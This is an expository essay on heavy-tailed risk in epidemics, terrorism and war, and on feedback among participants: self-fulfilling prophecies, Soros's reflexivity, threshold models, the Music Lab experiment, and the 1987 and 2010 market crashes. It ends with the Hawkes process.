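A few extreme cases dominate under either curve. The mean of Corral's fitted log-normal is about 25 million deaths per epidemic, five times the average in the data, and more than half of that mean comes from epidemics that would kill more people than are alive, which is impossible. Part of the disagreement is about words, since Corral reserves "fat-tailed" for power laws, while Taleb also uses it for other extremely thick tails.

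### What the statisticians objected to

Extreme value theory was decades old when *The Black Swan* came out, which helps explain why the book irritated some statisticians. *The American Statistician* published several responses in 2007, and MacTutor reprints extracts from them.

The most pointed complaint came from Aaron Brown, a friend of Taleb's, who found "ignorance of entire subfields of statistics" in the book and estimated that Taleb was "maybe 20 percent wrong", on matters central to statistical practice. He also thought the book had a lot of important material but little that was new to the profession.

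Robert Lund agreed that the extremes of a distribution often matter more than its mean, but called Taleb's book naive. One of Taleb's examples is a casino whose largest losses, including one from the kidnapping of the owner's daughter, had nothing to do with gambling. Lund replied that whether such losses matter depends on what one is modelling and what the data represent. A model of roulette can leave out kidnappings and still be a good model of roulette, but it is a bad guide to the casino's total risk.

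The journal's editors, Peter Westfall and Joseph Hilbe, accused Taleb of the error he warns against. They said he had met a few statisticians who ignored outliers and concluded from this small, biased sample that all statisticians do. They still recommended the book for its ideas.

Taleb answered that the book criticised statistics only in "a very narrow (but consequential) set of circumstances". He accepted ordinary statistics for thin-tailed quantities and for significance tests in psychology, where an outlier counts as one observation however extreme it is. He objected to using them where the size of an outcome matters as well as its frequency. For example, the value of a financial derivative may depend on the square or cube of a price change, which greatly magnifies any error about the tail.

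This narrower position is defensible, but the book goes further and calls the bell curve a "Great Intellectual Fraud". Brown was right that statisticians had suitable tools, but those tools leave much unresolved in the epidemic data, where only 25 cases lie in the tail.

### The chance of another September 11

Terrorism offers far more data. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. The September 11 attack on New York killed 2,749 people by their count. The next largest, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, in August 2007, killed about 500. September 11 therefore looks like an outlier, and they wanted to know whether it was one.

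The study removed September 11 from the data so that it could not influence the estimate. It drew thousands of random samples from the remaining attacks, fitted a tail to each, and calculated the chance that at least one attack would kill 2,749 people or more. For attacks with at least ten deaths, the tail exponent α was about 1.4. That gives each deadly attack roughly a one in 37,000 chance of being that large, and a 30 percent chance of at least one such attack over the whole period.

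A log-normal and a third curve, the stretched exponential, fitted the data about as well as the power law, so Clauset and Woodard reported all three. They also made forecasts for 2012 to 2021 under different assumptions about how many deadly attacks there would be each year:

| Tail model | 1968–2007 | 2012–2021, 400 attacks a year | 2012–2021, 2,000 a year | 2012–2021, 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
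| Power law | 30% | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 4% | 19% | 64% |

Letting the threshold vary raised the power-law estimate for 1968–2007 to 35 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 18 to 67 percent. Clauset and Woodard concluded that September 11 was not a statistical outlier. Its size alone therefore does not require treating it as a "dragon-king", the physicist Didier Sornette's term for an extreme event with its own mechanism.

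The conclusion is sound, since none of the estimates is close to the 1 percent treated as negligible, but the exact probability is much less certain. Using only international attacks, which made up 12 percent of the total, raised the estimate to 48 percent. A subset of the attacks cannot carry a higher risk than all of them together, so the estimate clearly depends on how one groups the attacks.

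De Marzo and colleagues used a method that estimates a maximum event size from past sizes, and they classed the same attacks as a Black Swan. Clauset and Woodard's curves have no maximum. A few hundred deaths at the top of the record cannot show which assumption is right.

The paper drew six published discussions. According to Paddock's *Editorial* (2013), they questioned how best to model rare events and whether terrorist attacks are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. The doubt about independence seems especially fair for forecasts, because airlines changed their cockpit doors after 2001 and deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of Iraq and Afghanistan. In the table, the number of attacks matters more than the choice of curve.

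### Whether war has declined

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over the long run. Part of his case was the "long peace" since 1945. The economist Michael Spagat points out that this phrase originally meant the absence of war between great powers. Taleb and Cirillo use it for a decline of war in general.

Taleb called the long peace a statistical illusion in a short online piece, and Pinker replied on his website (ProSocial World, *Steven Pinker and his critics*, 2012). In *Fooled by Belligerence*, Pinker said the attack surprised him. His chapter on major wars began with 21 pages on how historians read too much into trends, followed by a dozen on the thick tail of war sizes. So both men accept that the tail is thick, but they disagree about what can be concluded from seven quiet decades.

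Cirillo and Taleb (2015) made a fuller statistical case in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*. They collected 565 conflicts since AD 1 with more than 3,000 casualties each, including civil wars and mass killings by dictatorships. Above 25,000 casualties, they found an α of about 0.67. Wars with more than 5 million casualties came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differed from that average by more than a century. If such wars start at random at that rate, a gap of sixty years or more is about as likely as not, so sixty years without one is weak evidence of change.

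Old death tolls are often little more than guesses. Historians put the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China at 13 million deaths, but part of the apparent fall in population may reflect a shortage of officials to count taxpayers rather than deaths. To test whether such errors matter, Cirillo and Taleb recalculated α many times with some conflicts missing or their sizes altered. α hardly changed, because it depends on the logarithms of the sizes, so even doubling one death toll has little effect.

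It is harder to decide whether to count deaths or deaths per head. *No peace in our time?*, an online discussion of the paper, objected that a larger population should produce larger wars at the same level of violence. Cirillo and Taleb adjusted for this in a second set of figures. For wars that would kill 10 million people at today's population, the average wait falls from 133 years to 52. The chance of seventy years without such a war is then about one in four, which makes the long peace look more unusual, though still not remarkable.

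Clauset rejects dividing war deaths by world population because it assumes that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen bloodier. That is a good objection if the question is whether the causes of war have changed, but the per-capita figure is still needed to estimate a person's risk of dying in a war.

Clauset tested the long peace with a narrower and cleaner record of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, counting only battle deaths. For the large wars, the quarter that caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, α was 0.53. Large wars began every 6.2 years on average before 1940 and every 12.8 years afterwards. To see whether chance could explain the difference, he kept the real starting dates and gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical sizes. A peace at least as long and as quiet as the real one appeared in 62 percent of these simulated histories.

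On this model, the chance of a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43 percent per century. The post-war pattern would have to last about another hundred years to become statistically significant.

If a halving in the rate of large wars takes more than 150 years to detect, failing to detect one now is poor evidence that nothing changed. Clauset accepts this and rules out only a dramatic shift. Cirillo and Taleb are less consistent, since their abstract describes the results as "at variance" with the long peace, but in the body of the paper they write that the data are neither for nor against a structural change. The second statement is correct. Pinker could still be right, but he would need evidence about the causes of war, because too little time has passed to detect a change from the count of wars alone.

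*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) examines how wars become large, using yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. Large wars grew through escalation; they were not unusually long, and most did not start with intense fighting. In any further year of war, there was about a 10 percent chance that deaths would at least double and about a 1 percent chance that they would increase tenfold or more. Simulations that included escalation closely matched the historical sizes of wars, while those without it produced wars that were too small.

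Civil wars tended to de-escalate once they became very deadly, but wars between states did not. Very large civil wars are therefore rarer than the power law for interstate wars would imply. This is a problem for Cirillo and Taleb's use of a single α for both kinds of war. The result for interstate wars is less secure, because only 18 had usable yearly data and the simulation used escalation rates from civil wars. Clauset and colleagues still describe claims of a lasting decline in war as controversial.

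### Pandemics and the missing mean

An infinite mean cannot be literally true of pandemic deaths, because no disease can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb had the same problem with wars and used the same solution for both. They stretch the scale so that the world population *H* moves off to infinity, fit a Pareto tail to the stretched numbers, and then convert back. With *L* as the smallest size considered, a death toll *y* becomes:

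z = L − H × ln((H − y) / (H − L))

This conversion barely changes the death toll of any epidemic on record. With a population of 7.7 billion, the Black Death's 137.5 million deaths become about 139 million. But the toll of an epidemic that killed 99 percent of humanity would become about 35 billion. After converting back, Cirillo and Taleb obtained a finite average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above 200,000, compared with an average of 13.9 million in the data. They call the higher figure the shadow mean because the record does not yet contain the events that would raise the observed average to that level. They also argue that officials should never compare pandemic deaths with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders, which have thin tails.

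The warning about ladders holds whatever the exact curve, but the shadow mean depends on it. Corral showed in 2024 that converting back concentrates probability just below the extinction of humanity, for no biological reason. With α at 0.62, roughly one in 700 epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths would kill most people on Earth, and these would account for more than a third of the mean.

Corral then tried other ways of limiting the tail, all equally arbitrary. The mean for epidemics above 200,000 deaths ranged from 2.7 million to 29.9 million. Most of the curves are nearly identical up to about a billion deaths, and a record of 72 epidemics has only about a 1 percent chance of including one that large. So we can't tell from the record which curve is right. Corral concludes that calculating the mean is pointless and that people should measure the risk in other ways. The same difficulty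 affects any tail expectation, which weights the outcomes beyond a threshold by their size.

It is easier to estimate how often epidemics will exceed a given size, as long as that size is within the range already observed. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, examined 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They measured intensity as deaths per year divided by world population, and found an α of 0.71. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and effective treatments had changed how epidemics end.

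Their model, unlike Clauset's model of war, lets the rate of new outbreaks change, and the yearly number of epidemics varied ninefold over the period. At the rate of 2000 to 2019, an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would occur about once in 400 years, and one as intense as COVID-19 about once in 59. COVID-19 would have been worse without lockdowns and other measures. If it had killed eight times as many people, an epidemic of that intensity would occur about once in 209 years, and a person who lived 100 years would have a 38 percent chance of experiencing one. If new diseases emerged three times as often, which environmental change might cause, that chance would double to 76 percent.

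These estimates look more precise than they are. The 95 percent interval for COVID-19 is 55 to 64 years, but it allows only for errors of up to 50 percent in the historical records, not for the possibility that the tail has a different shape or that the recent rate of outbreaks will not last. A health ministry could reasonably plan for another pandemic like COVID-19 within a few generations, but it should not rely on the figure of 59 years.

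## Recognising feedback among thinking participants

Many different processes produce fat tails, so finding one does not explain how the largest wars, crashes or epidemics became so large. One possible cause in social systems is that people act on their expectations, and their actions then change what happens. A society can bring about a disaster this way without a large outside shock and without anyone wanting it.

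### Prophecies that change the outcome

The sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, told a parable about a bank. The Last National Bank is sound, but one Wednesday in 1932 a rumour spreads that it cannot repay its depositors. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, others see the queues and believe the rumour, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

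Robert K. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to behave in ways that make it true. For example, a false rumour that a bank is insolvent can start a run that makes it fail. Whoever spread the rumour can then cite the failure as proof that the bank was insolvent all along. Anyone who wants to check that claim needs the bank's accounts from before the run.

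A prediction can also prevent the event it describes. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy". If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and fill it. Similarly, a warning can prove wrong because people heed it.

Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". In the Greek story, an oracle foretells that Oedipus will kill his father and marry his mother. His parents abandon him as a baby to prevent this, so he does not recognise them when he meets them as an adult, and the prophecy comes true. Popper at first thought that the effect separated the social sciences from the natural ones, but later noticed that expectations also influence outcomes in biology. He still held that all sciences should use the same method. *Popper and the Oedipus effect* argues that he never reconciled this view with the effect.

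Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, sets two tests for Merton's concept. A different belief would have led to a different outcome, and at least some of the people involved must wrongly think that their belief merely reflects the facts. British drivers keep left because they expect others to, but they know this, so Biggs classes it as a convention. The first test matters more for judging a disaster. A depositor who knows that the bank is sound, and withdraws only because others are panicking, does as much damage as one who believes the rumour.

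The first test is hard to apply outside a laboratory. Merton's main real-world example was American trade unions that excluded Black workers because they regarded them as strikebreakers. Exclusion left those workers with few other jobs, so many did break strikes. His evidence was that strikebreaking by Black workers virtually disappeared in industries where unions had admitted them. Comparing what happens with and without the loop is a good way to look for feedback.

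### Soros on fallibility and reflexivity

George Soros, the hedge fund manager, studied under Popper at the London School of Economics in the 1950s and built a theory of markets on similar ideas. It rests on two principles, which he admits are "sheer common sense" (Soros, 2009, *General Theory of Reflexivity*). Fallibility means that people always have a partial and distorted view of a situation they take part in. Reflexivity means that these views can change the situation, because people act on them. One of his examples is that treating drug addicts as criminals creates criminal behaviour.

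Soros argues that thinking has a cognitive function, in which people try to understand the world, and a manipulative function, in which they try to change it. Causation runs from the world to the mind in the first and from the mind to the world in the second. The two functions can interfere with each other. "It is raining" is true or false whatever anyone believes, but "This is a revolutionary moment" may become true if enough people act on it, so nobody can check it against facts that are already settled.

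His main examples come from markets. *Reflexivity in Social Systems* (Umpleby, 2007) describes one, a boom in conglomerates. As an illustration, suppose a technology company earns $1 million a year and has a million shares priced at $30, or 30 times earnings. It buys a soup maker that also earns $1 million but is worth only $10 million, and pays with 333,333 new shares. The combined company earns $2 million on 1.33 million shares, so earnings per share rise from $1 to $1.50, although neither business has improved.

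Investors who take the rise in earnings per share as a sign of brilliant management will keep paying 30 times earnings. The share price then goes to $45, which makes the next acquisition even cheaper. Once they notice that half the profits come from soup, the price falls back towards $30. Their mistake mispriced the company, and the high price in turn allowed it to raise its earnings per share.

Soros argued in a 2013 essay, *Fallibility, reflexivity and the human uncertainty principle*, that every bubble combines a real trend with a misconception about it. In a housing boom, the trend is easy credit, and the misconception is that the value of houses does not depend on how easily people can borrow. Lenders see rising prices and few defaults, so they relax their standards, which pushes prices up further.

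A bubble can also grow on belief alone. Biggs uses Charles Ponzi's 1920 scheme in Boston as a natural experiment because it had no real business behind it. Ponzi promised a 50 percent return in 45 days and paid early investors with the money of later ones. By January his agent had recruited 17 people. Investment quadrupled every month, and about 20,000 people invested in July. Most did not withdraw even when the authorities began to investigate, so they evidently believed in the returns.

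Soros uses an unusual definition of feedback, in which positive feedback drives people's views and the actual situation further apart and negative feedback brings them closer together. This definition fits bubbles, but it would make Merton's bank run a case of negative feedback, since the depositors' belief ends up matching the bank's condition. Under the usual definition, positive feedback amplifies a change, which covers both bubbles and bank runs.

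### A bank run in numbers

Suppose each depositor asks three others, chosen at random, whether they intend to withdraw, and decides to withdraw if at least two say yes. If a fraction *p* of depositors intend to withdraw, the chance that all three say yes is *p*³, and the chance that exactly two do is 3*p*²(1 − *p*). Adding these gives the fraction that will withdraw:

new fraction = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

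An expectation fulfils itself when *p* is 0, 0.5 or 1. If everyone expects nobody to withdraw, nobody does, and if everyone expects a full run, one happens. The expectation of one half is unstable, because each round of asking makes a small deviation from it about 50 percent larger.

| Rounds of asking | Starting at 49% | Starting at 51% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46.6% | 53.4% |
| 6 | 38.8% | 61.2% |
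| 9 | 16.8% | 83.2% |
| 12 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

A poll of a thousand depositors has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it could not reliably distinguish the two starting points. Even a regulator who knew the rule exactly could not say whether the bank would survive, but could rule out a lasting outcome in which a third of depositors withdraw and the rest stay.

Real depositors also care whether the bank is solvent, and this seems to have mattered more than Merton's parable suggests. Biggs reviewed studies of American banks before federal deposit insurance. In the panic of 1893, banks that suspended withdrawals and later reopened had been statistically indistinguishable from those that escaped trouble, so runs did hit sound banks. In the 1920s, insurance schemes in some states roughly halved suspensions caused by runs, but runs caused only a small proportion of all suspensions.

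The banks that failed in the 1930s, including those in the Chicago panic of 1932 that inspired the parable, had been weaker beforehand than the banks that survived. Large depositors knew more about a bank's finances and tended to keep their money in sound banks. This evidence, which runs only to 2009, suggests that a panic could close a healthy bank temporarily but seldom destroyed it.

### Why a published forecast can still come true

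In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody can publish a correct forecast if forecasts change behaviour. He reasoned that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so turn out wrong. If the forecaster corrected for people's reactions, they would react to the corrected forecast, and so on forever. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts this argument.

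In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, found a way out of this regress. Grunberg and Modigliani describe it in *Reflexive Prediction*, a later reply to a critic. Suppose that drivers can enter a city by a bridge or a tunnel, and that a forecast that a fraction *p* will use the bridge leads a fraction 1 − *p* to use it. If the forecast is 80 percent, 20 percent use the bridge, and if the forecaster then changes the forecast to 20 percent, 80 percent use it. Forecasts corrected in this way never come true, but a forecast of 50 percent does.

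A graph in a square is enough to show the general argument. The horizontal axis shows the published forecast, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis shows the outcome it causes. A forecast comes true where the two are equal, on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve of outcomes starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal at least once.

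Real reactions may well have jumps. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics think the theorem rarely applies for this reason. For example, if a bar's 100 regulars all come when forecast attendance is below 60 and all stay at home otherwise, no forecast comes true.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can get around this by choosing their forecasts partly at random. If the bar announces 59 on six nights out of ten and 60 on the other four, the average forecast and the average attendance are both about 60, but each night the bar is either full or empty. Perdomo shows that forecasts that are right on average in this way always exist and that an algorithm can find them efficiently, but that they may explain none of the variation in outcomes.

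A forecaster can know that a correct forecast exists without knowing what it is. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole curve relating the published forecast to the outcome, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that when the economy is itself uncertain, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

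The bank run's curve meets the diagonal three times, so a regulator whom everyone believes can announce that nobody will withdraw, or that everybody will, and be right either way. The regulator's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it understood the bank's finances. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) notes that if forecasters keep correcting their forecasts in response to what happens, the forecast they settle on can depend on where they started.

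Palacio-Vera helps to tell these situations apart by distinguishing "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a run are trackers, and he finds that the main obstacle to a correct public forecast about them is getting them to believe the forecaster. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. Their reactions tend to pull the outcome towards a single value, so anyone who can forecast it privately can usually also forecast it in public.

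### One person in a crowd of a hundred

The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed that a crowd's behaviour can depend heavily on one person. In his model, each member of a crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the one with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting.

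If the threshold of 1 is changed to 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody has a threshold of 1, so the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Anyone who saw only the results would probably conclude that the first crowd was far angrier. A survey of average opinion would not have helped either, because the size of the riot depends on whether there is a gap in the sequence of thresholds.

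In a large crowd one person matters less, but sudden jumps remain. *Exact Scaling Theory of Social Tipping Phenomena in Finite Populations* (2026) analyses a population whose thresholds cluster around one half, and the formula for its response turns out to be the bank-run formula. Some fraction *s* acts regardless of what others do and never stops. The final fraction *x* taking part is then the smallest solution of:

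*x* = *s* + (1 − *s*)(3*x*² − 2*x*³)

At *s* = 1/9 the solutions are 1/4 and 1. Participation stops at about a quarter if slightly fewer than one person in nine acts regardless of what others do, but everyone joins if slightly more do. A bank could therefore lose all its depositors if 12 percent of them needed cash for their own reasons, but survive if 10 percent did.

The crowd of 100 is fragile partly because nobody in it acts on impulse. If anyone else throws a stone on impulse, there are two rioters, and the riot spreads to everyone despite the gap. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) call this spontaneous instigation in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. A little randomness in individuals can make a group's behaviour more predictable, so Granovetter's example probably overstates how often one person decides the outcome.

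### Why 1989 came as a surprise

The economist Timur Kuran used thresholds to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. He published the theory in April 1989, months before the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell, and in 1991 he applied it to their collapse. In a dictatorship, many people who dislike the government pretend to support it. Each mistakes the others' pretence for real support and so overestimates how strong the government is.

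People differ in how much visible opposition they need before they will risk joining it. A slightly larger protest than usual may bring out the next most willing group, whose presence makes it safer for the group after that. Neither the secret police nor the dissidents can predict this, because people hide the opinions that determine when they would join. After the government falls, people talk openly about how much they hated it, so the revolution looks inevitable in hindsight.

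Kuran cited a survey of East Germans taken a few months after the revolution. Only 5 percent said that a year earlier they had expected it, 18 percent said they had expected it but not so fast, and 76 percent said it had completely surprised them. Hindsight bias should have led people to overstate their foresight, so the true share who were surprised was probably at least as high.

Kuran's theory explains why the revolution was a surprise better than it explains why it happened. Mikhail Gorbachev had signalled that Soviet troops would no longer rescue the governments of Eastern Europe, which made protest less dangerous for everyone. Nobody has measured how much of the change came from this and how much from protesters encouraging one another. If the governments had survived, Kuran could have said that people's thresholds for joining a protest were too high. A fairer test would compare what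 people say anonymously with what they say in public, before any unrest begins.

Simulations cannot settle the question either. In *On the dynamics of social conflicts*, Bellomo, Herrero and Tosin (2012) modelled how inequality and opposition to a government can reinforce each other. They described the result as the possible early stages of a Black Swan, but did not analyse a fully developed one.

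### Running a market eight times

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts reran a small market, which historians cannot do with the events of 1989. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), the three sociologists set up a website called Music Lab with 48 songs by little-known bands. The 14,341 participants, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to the songs, rate them and download them for free.

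The researchers assigned participants at random. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands, and the researchers used their downloads to measure each song's appeal. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with no downloads. In the first of two experiments the songs appeared in random order, and in the second the site listed them by popularity, which made the download counts harder to ignore.

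The charts in the eight worlds differed too much for appeal alone to have decided success. Popular songs took a larger share of downloads when participants could see one another's choices, and which songs became popular varied more from world to world. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment. The song "Lockdown" by the band 52metro came 26th among participants who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another.

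The best songs still rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but a song in the top five for appeal had only about an even chance of finishing in the top five in any given world. Better information about the songs would not have removed this uncertainty, since the songs were identical in all eight worlds. The experiment is strong evidence that feedback can make success unpredictable, but downloading a free song is a much smaller decision than withdrawing one's savings or defying a dictatorship.

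In a later version, which Biggs describes, Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity rankings partway through, so that the most downloaded song appeared to be the least downloaded. Songs gained downloads when they were falsely shown as popular and lost them when they were falsely shown as unpopular. Over time, however, the very best songs recovered. The false rankings had a large effect on downloads, but it faded where people could judge the songs for themselves.

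Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran a similar test on 101,281 reader comments on a news website. They gave some new comments a random positive vote. The next reader was 32 percent more likely to vote for those comments, and their final ratings were 25 percent higher on average. Readers amplified this error, but they corrected random negative votes, which had no such lasting effect.

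### Objections to reflexivity

Critics often tell Soros that reflexivity is obvious. He partly agrees, but replies that economists have "studiously ignored" it. Umpleby adds that a new theory should be compared with the theory it would replace rather than with common sense, which differs between people and changes over time.

That is a reasonable reply, but economists had not ignored the subject. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* traces a line from the 1954 papers to John Muth's 1961 theory of rational expectations, in which people's forecasts are right on average. The same line leads to the "sunspot" models of the 1980s, in which an economy has several self-fulfilling outcomes and an irrelevant signal decides between them. According to Beinhocker (2013), in *Reflexivity, complexity, and the nature of social science*, rational expectations leaves out fallibility. The theory allows beliefs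 and the world to affect each other, but assumes that people already have the right model.

A more serious problem is that Soros's theory is vague. He says that a boom may pass or fail several tests along the way and that negative feedback may end it at any time, a description that fits almost any price chart. He concedes that his theory is pseudo-scientific by Popper's standards, although he says the same of orthodox economics. He supports his theory with his own investment record, which he says was good in public markets but not in private equity. But one investor's record is weak evidence, since it may owe much to luck.

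Beinhocker tries to define reflexivity more precisely. A reflexive system must have an environment and at least one agent with a goal. The agent must perceive the environment, act on it, and have an internal model that connects what it perceives to what it does. A thermostat meets all these conditions, so Beinhocker adds two more. The agent must be able to revise its model, including the rules in it. The system must also be complex, with different agents interacting and effects out of proportion to their causes. These agents can learn, but the complexity makes it hard for them to learn correctly.

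By this definition, Granovetter's crowd is not reflexive, because its members never change their thresholds. The depositors who ask three others and follow the majority are not reflexive either. Simple feedback with fixed rules is therefore enough to produce a large surprise. Reflexivity adds a difficulty because people can change their rules after living through a run or a crash, so a model fitted to the last one may fail in the next.

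Beinhocker counts a bacterium swimming towards sugar as a reflexive system with one agent, which does not fit easily with the requirement in his definition that different agents interact. He argues more broadly that reflexivity need not involve human thought, and that stock-trading programs can also be reflexive. Soros accepted in a postscript to his essay that he had drawn too sharp a line between the social and natural sciences.

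Beinhocker also distinguishes forecasting from testing. Darwin's theory could not forecast how a species would evolve, but it implied that very old rocks should contain fossils, which geologists found about a century later. Similarly, a theory of bubbles could be worth testing even if it never predicted the date of a crash.

Fat tails are a poor test for feedback among thinking participants, however. Soros suggests that his theory partly explains them, because investors hold simple views and switch abruptly from one to the opposite. But earthquakes also have fat tails, and they involve no thinking. For each whole step up in magnitude, earthquakes become about ten times rarer and release about 32 times as much energy. That gives a tail exponent α of about 0.67 for energy, the same value that Cirillo and Taleb found for casualties in war. Earthquakes also have feedback, since one can trigger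 others. Seismologists measure it with a branching ratio, the average number of further earthquakes that each one directly triggers.

Feedback among people also often stabilises things, and Soros says this negative feedback is the more common kind. When the price of bread rises, shoppers buy less of it, which holds the price down. When the price of a share rises, some investors sell because it has become expensive, while others buy because they expect the rise to continue. Whether the price settles or keeps rising depends on which group has more money, and a few months of rising prices can turn cautious investors into eager ones.

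## Measuring feedback in markets and looking for warning signs

Exchanges record every trade and price change, often to the millisecond, so researchers can study feedback in markets in far more detail than in a riot or a revolution. The crashes of 19 October 1987 and 6 May 2010 led to official inquiries into who sold, when and why. In both crashes, some of the selling followed automatic rules, and the effects of that selling triggered more selling under the same rules.

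### The crash of October 1987

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 20 percent on Monday 19 October 1987. It had already lost more than 9 percent the week before, after the government reported a large trade deficit and a congressional committee proposed ending tax breaks that encouraged takeovers. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) reconstructs what happened next.

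Much of the suspicion fell on portfolio insurance, a strategy for limiting an investor's losses. Investors used a computer model to calculate how much of a portfolio to hold in stocks, and they reduced that amount as prices fell. Suppose a fund has $100 million and its managers never want it to drop below $80 million. A simple version of the rule is to hold three times the difference, or $60 million, in stocks and the rest in cash. If stocks fall 10 percent, the stocks are worth $54 million and the fund is worth $94 million. The rule now allows only $42 million in stocks, so the fund must sell $12 million. This can protect a single fund, but when many funds sell at once, they push prices down and then have to sell more under the same rule.

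Most insurers sold index futures, contracts whose value follows the index, because these were cheaper to trade than the stocks. Their selling pushed the futures price below the value of the stocks. Index arbitrageurs, traders who profit from such gaps, then bought futures and sold stocks, which spread the fall to the New York Stock Exchange.

Other feedback loops added to the selling. By Friday evening the insurers had sold less than their models required, and some firms expected the remaining sales and sold first. On Monday so many sell orders arrived that by 10 o'clock 95 stocks, 30 percent of the index by value, had not opened for trading. Investors with losses on futures also had to add to their deposits, and these margin calls, about ten times their average size, left less money for buying. In the early afternoon, news reports said that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission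 (SEC) might discuss a brief halt in trading. Traders sold because they feared a halt would leave them unable to sell.

Officials disagreed about how much portfolio insurance mattered. Portfolio insurers made about 40 percent of futures sales that day, not counting sales by market makers, and a presidential commission gave them a central role in its account of the crash. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the futures traded, said portfolio insurance was only one of many sources of selling. The acting chairman of the futures regulator said the trading patterns did not fit the cascade theory. An article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, *Stock Market Crashes*, concludes that the futures markets worked properly and that the stock market failed because it could not handle the volume of orders.

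Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*, doubted that computers had changed much, because people have always sold when prices fall. In his survey just after the 1987 crash, 10.2 percent of institutions said they had some policy of selling to stop losses, but only 5.5 percent used portfolio insurance. About a third of individual investors and half of institutions said they had thought or talked about the 1929 crash in the days before the 1987 one. Hindsight may have inflated those figures. Still, none of the 605 individuals mentioned the tax proposal that the presidential commission had named as a trigger.

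The next day's trading offers some evidence of a loop between the two markets. Around noon, the Chicago exchanges suspended trading in many index options and futures, and stocks began to rise. They fell again after the futures market reopened just after 1 o'clock. This is only one comparison of the market with and without the loop, and other events could also have affected prices. The Federal Reserve had promised that morning to supply cash to the financial system, and companies were announcing that they would buy back their own shares.

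### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, when investors were already worried about European government debt, a trader started selling 75,000 E-mini S&P 500 futures contracts. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, which summarises the regulators' joint report, the trader used an algorithm that sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

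Volume was a poor measure of how much buyers wanted. High-frequency traders, who typically hold contracts only briefly, bought some of the first contracts and resold many of them to one another. Each resale added to the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, such an algorithm sells 900 in the next. If traders pass the same contracts around until the volume reaches 50,000, it sells 4,500, even though nobody new wants to buy.

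FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the report's finding that in the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 p.m., high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of the total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold shares, as in 1987. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, which briefly erased $1 trillion in market value, according to CNN Money (2010). The exchange's systems then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices stopped falling and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour.

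Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry doubted the official explanation. Still, bad news about American companies does not easily explain the quick recovery, since the news would have had to reverse within minutes.

### How a Hawkes process works

To measure how much ordinary market activity comes from feedback, researchers use the Hawkes process, a model that seismologists also apply to aftershocks. It works as follows:

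1. Outside events, such as price changes caused by news, arrive at random at an average rate μ.
2. Every event, whatever caused it, makes further events more likely for a while and directly triggers *n* others on average.
3. Each of those events triggers *n* more on average, and so on.

The expected rate of events at time *t* is:

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ φ(*t* − *t*ᵢ)

The sum runs over all past events, and φ describes how quickly the influence of each one fades. The total area under φ is *n*, the branching ratio. One outside event leads to *n* events in the first generation, *n*² in the second and *n*³ in the third. Including the outside event itself, the average total is:

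1 + *n* + *n*² + *n*³ + … = 1/(1 − *n*)

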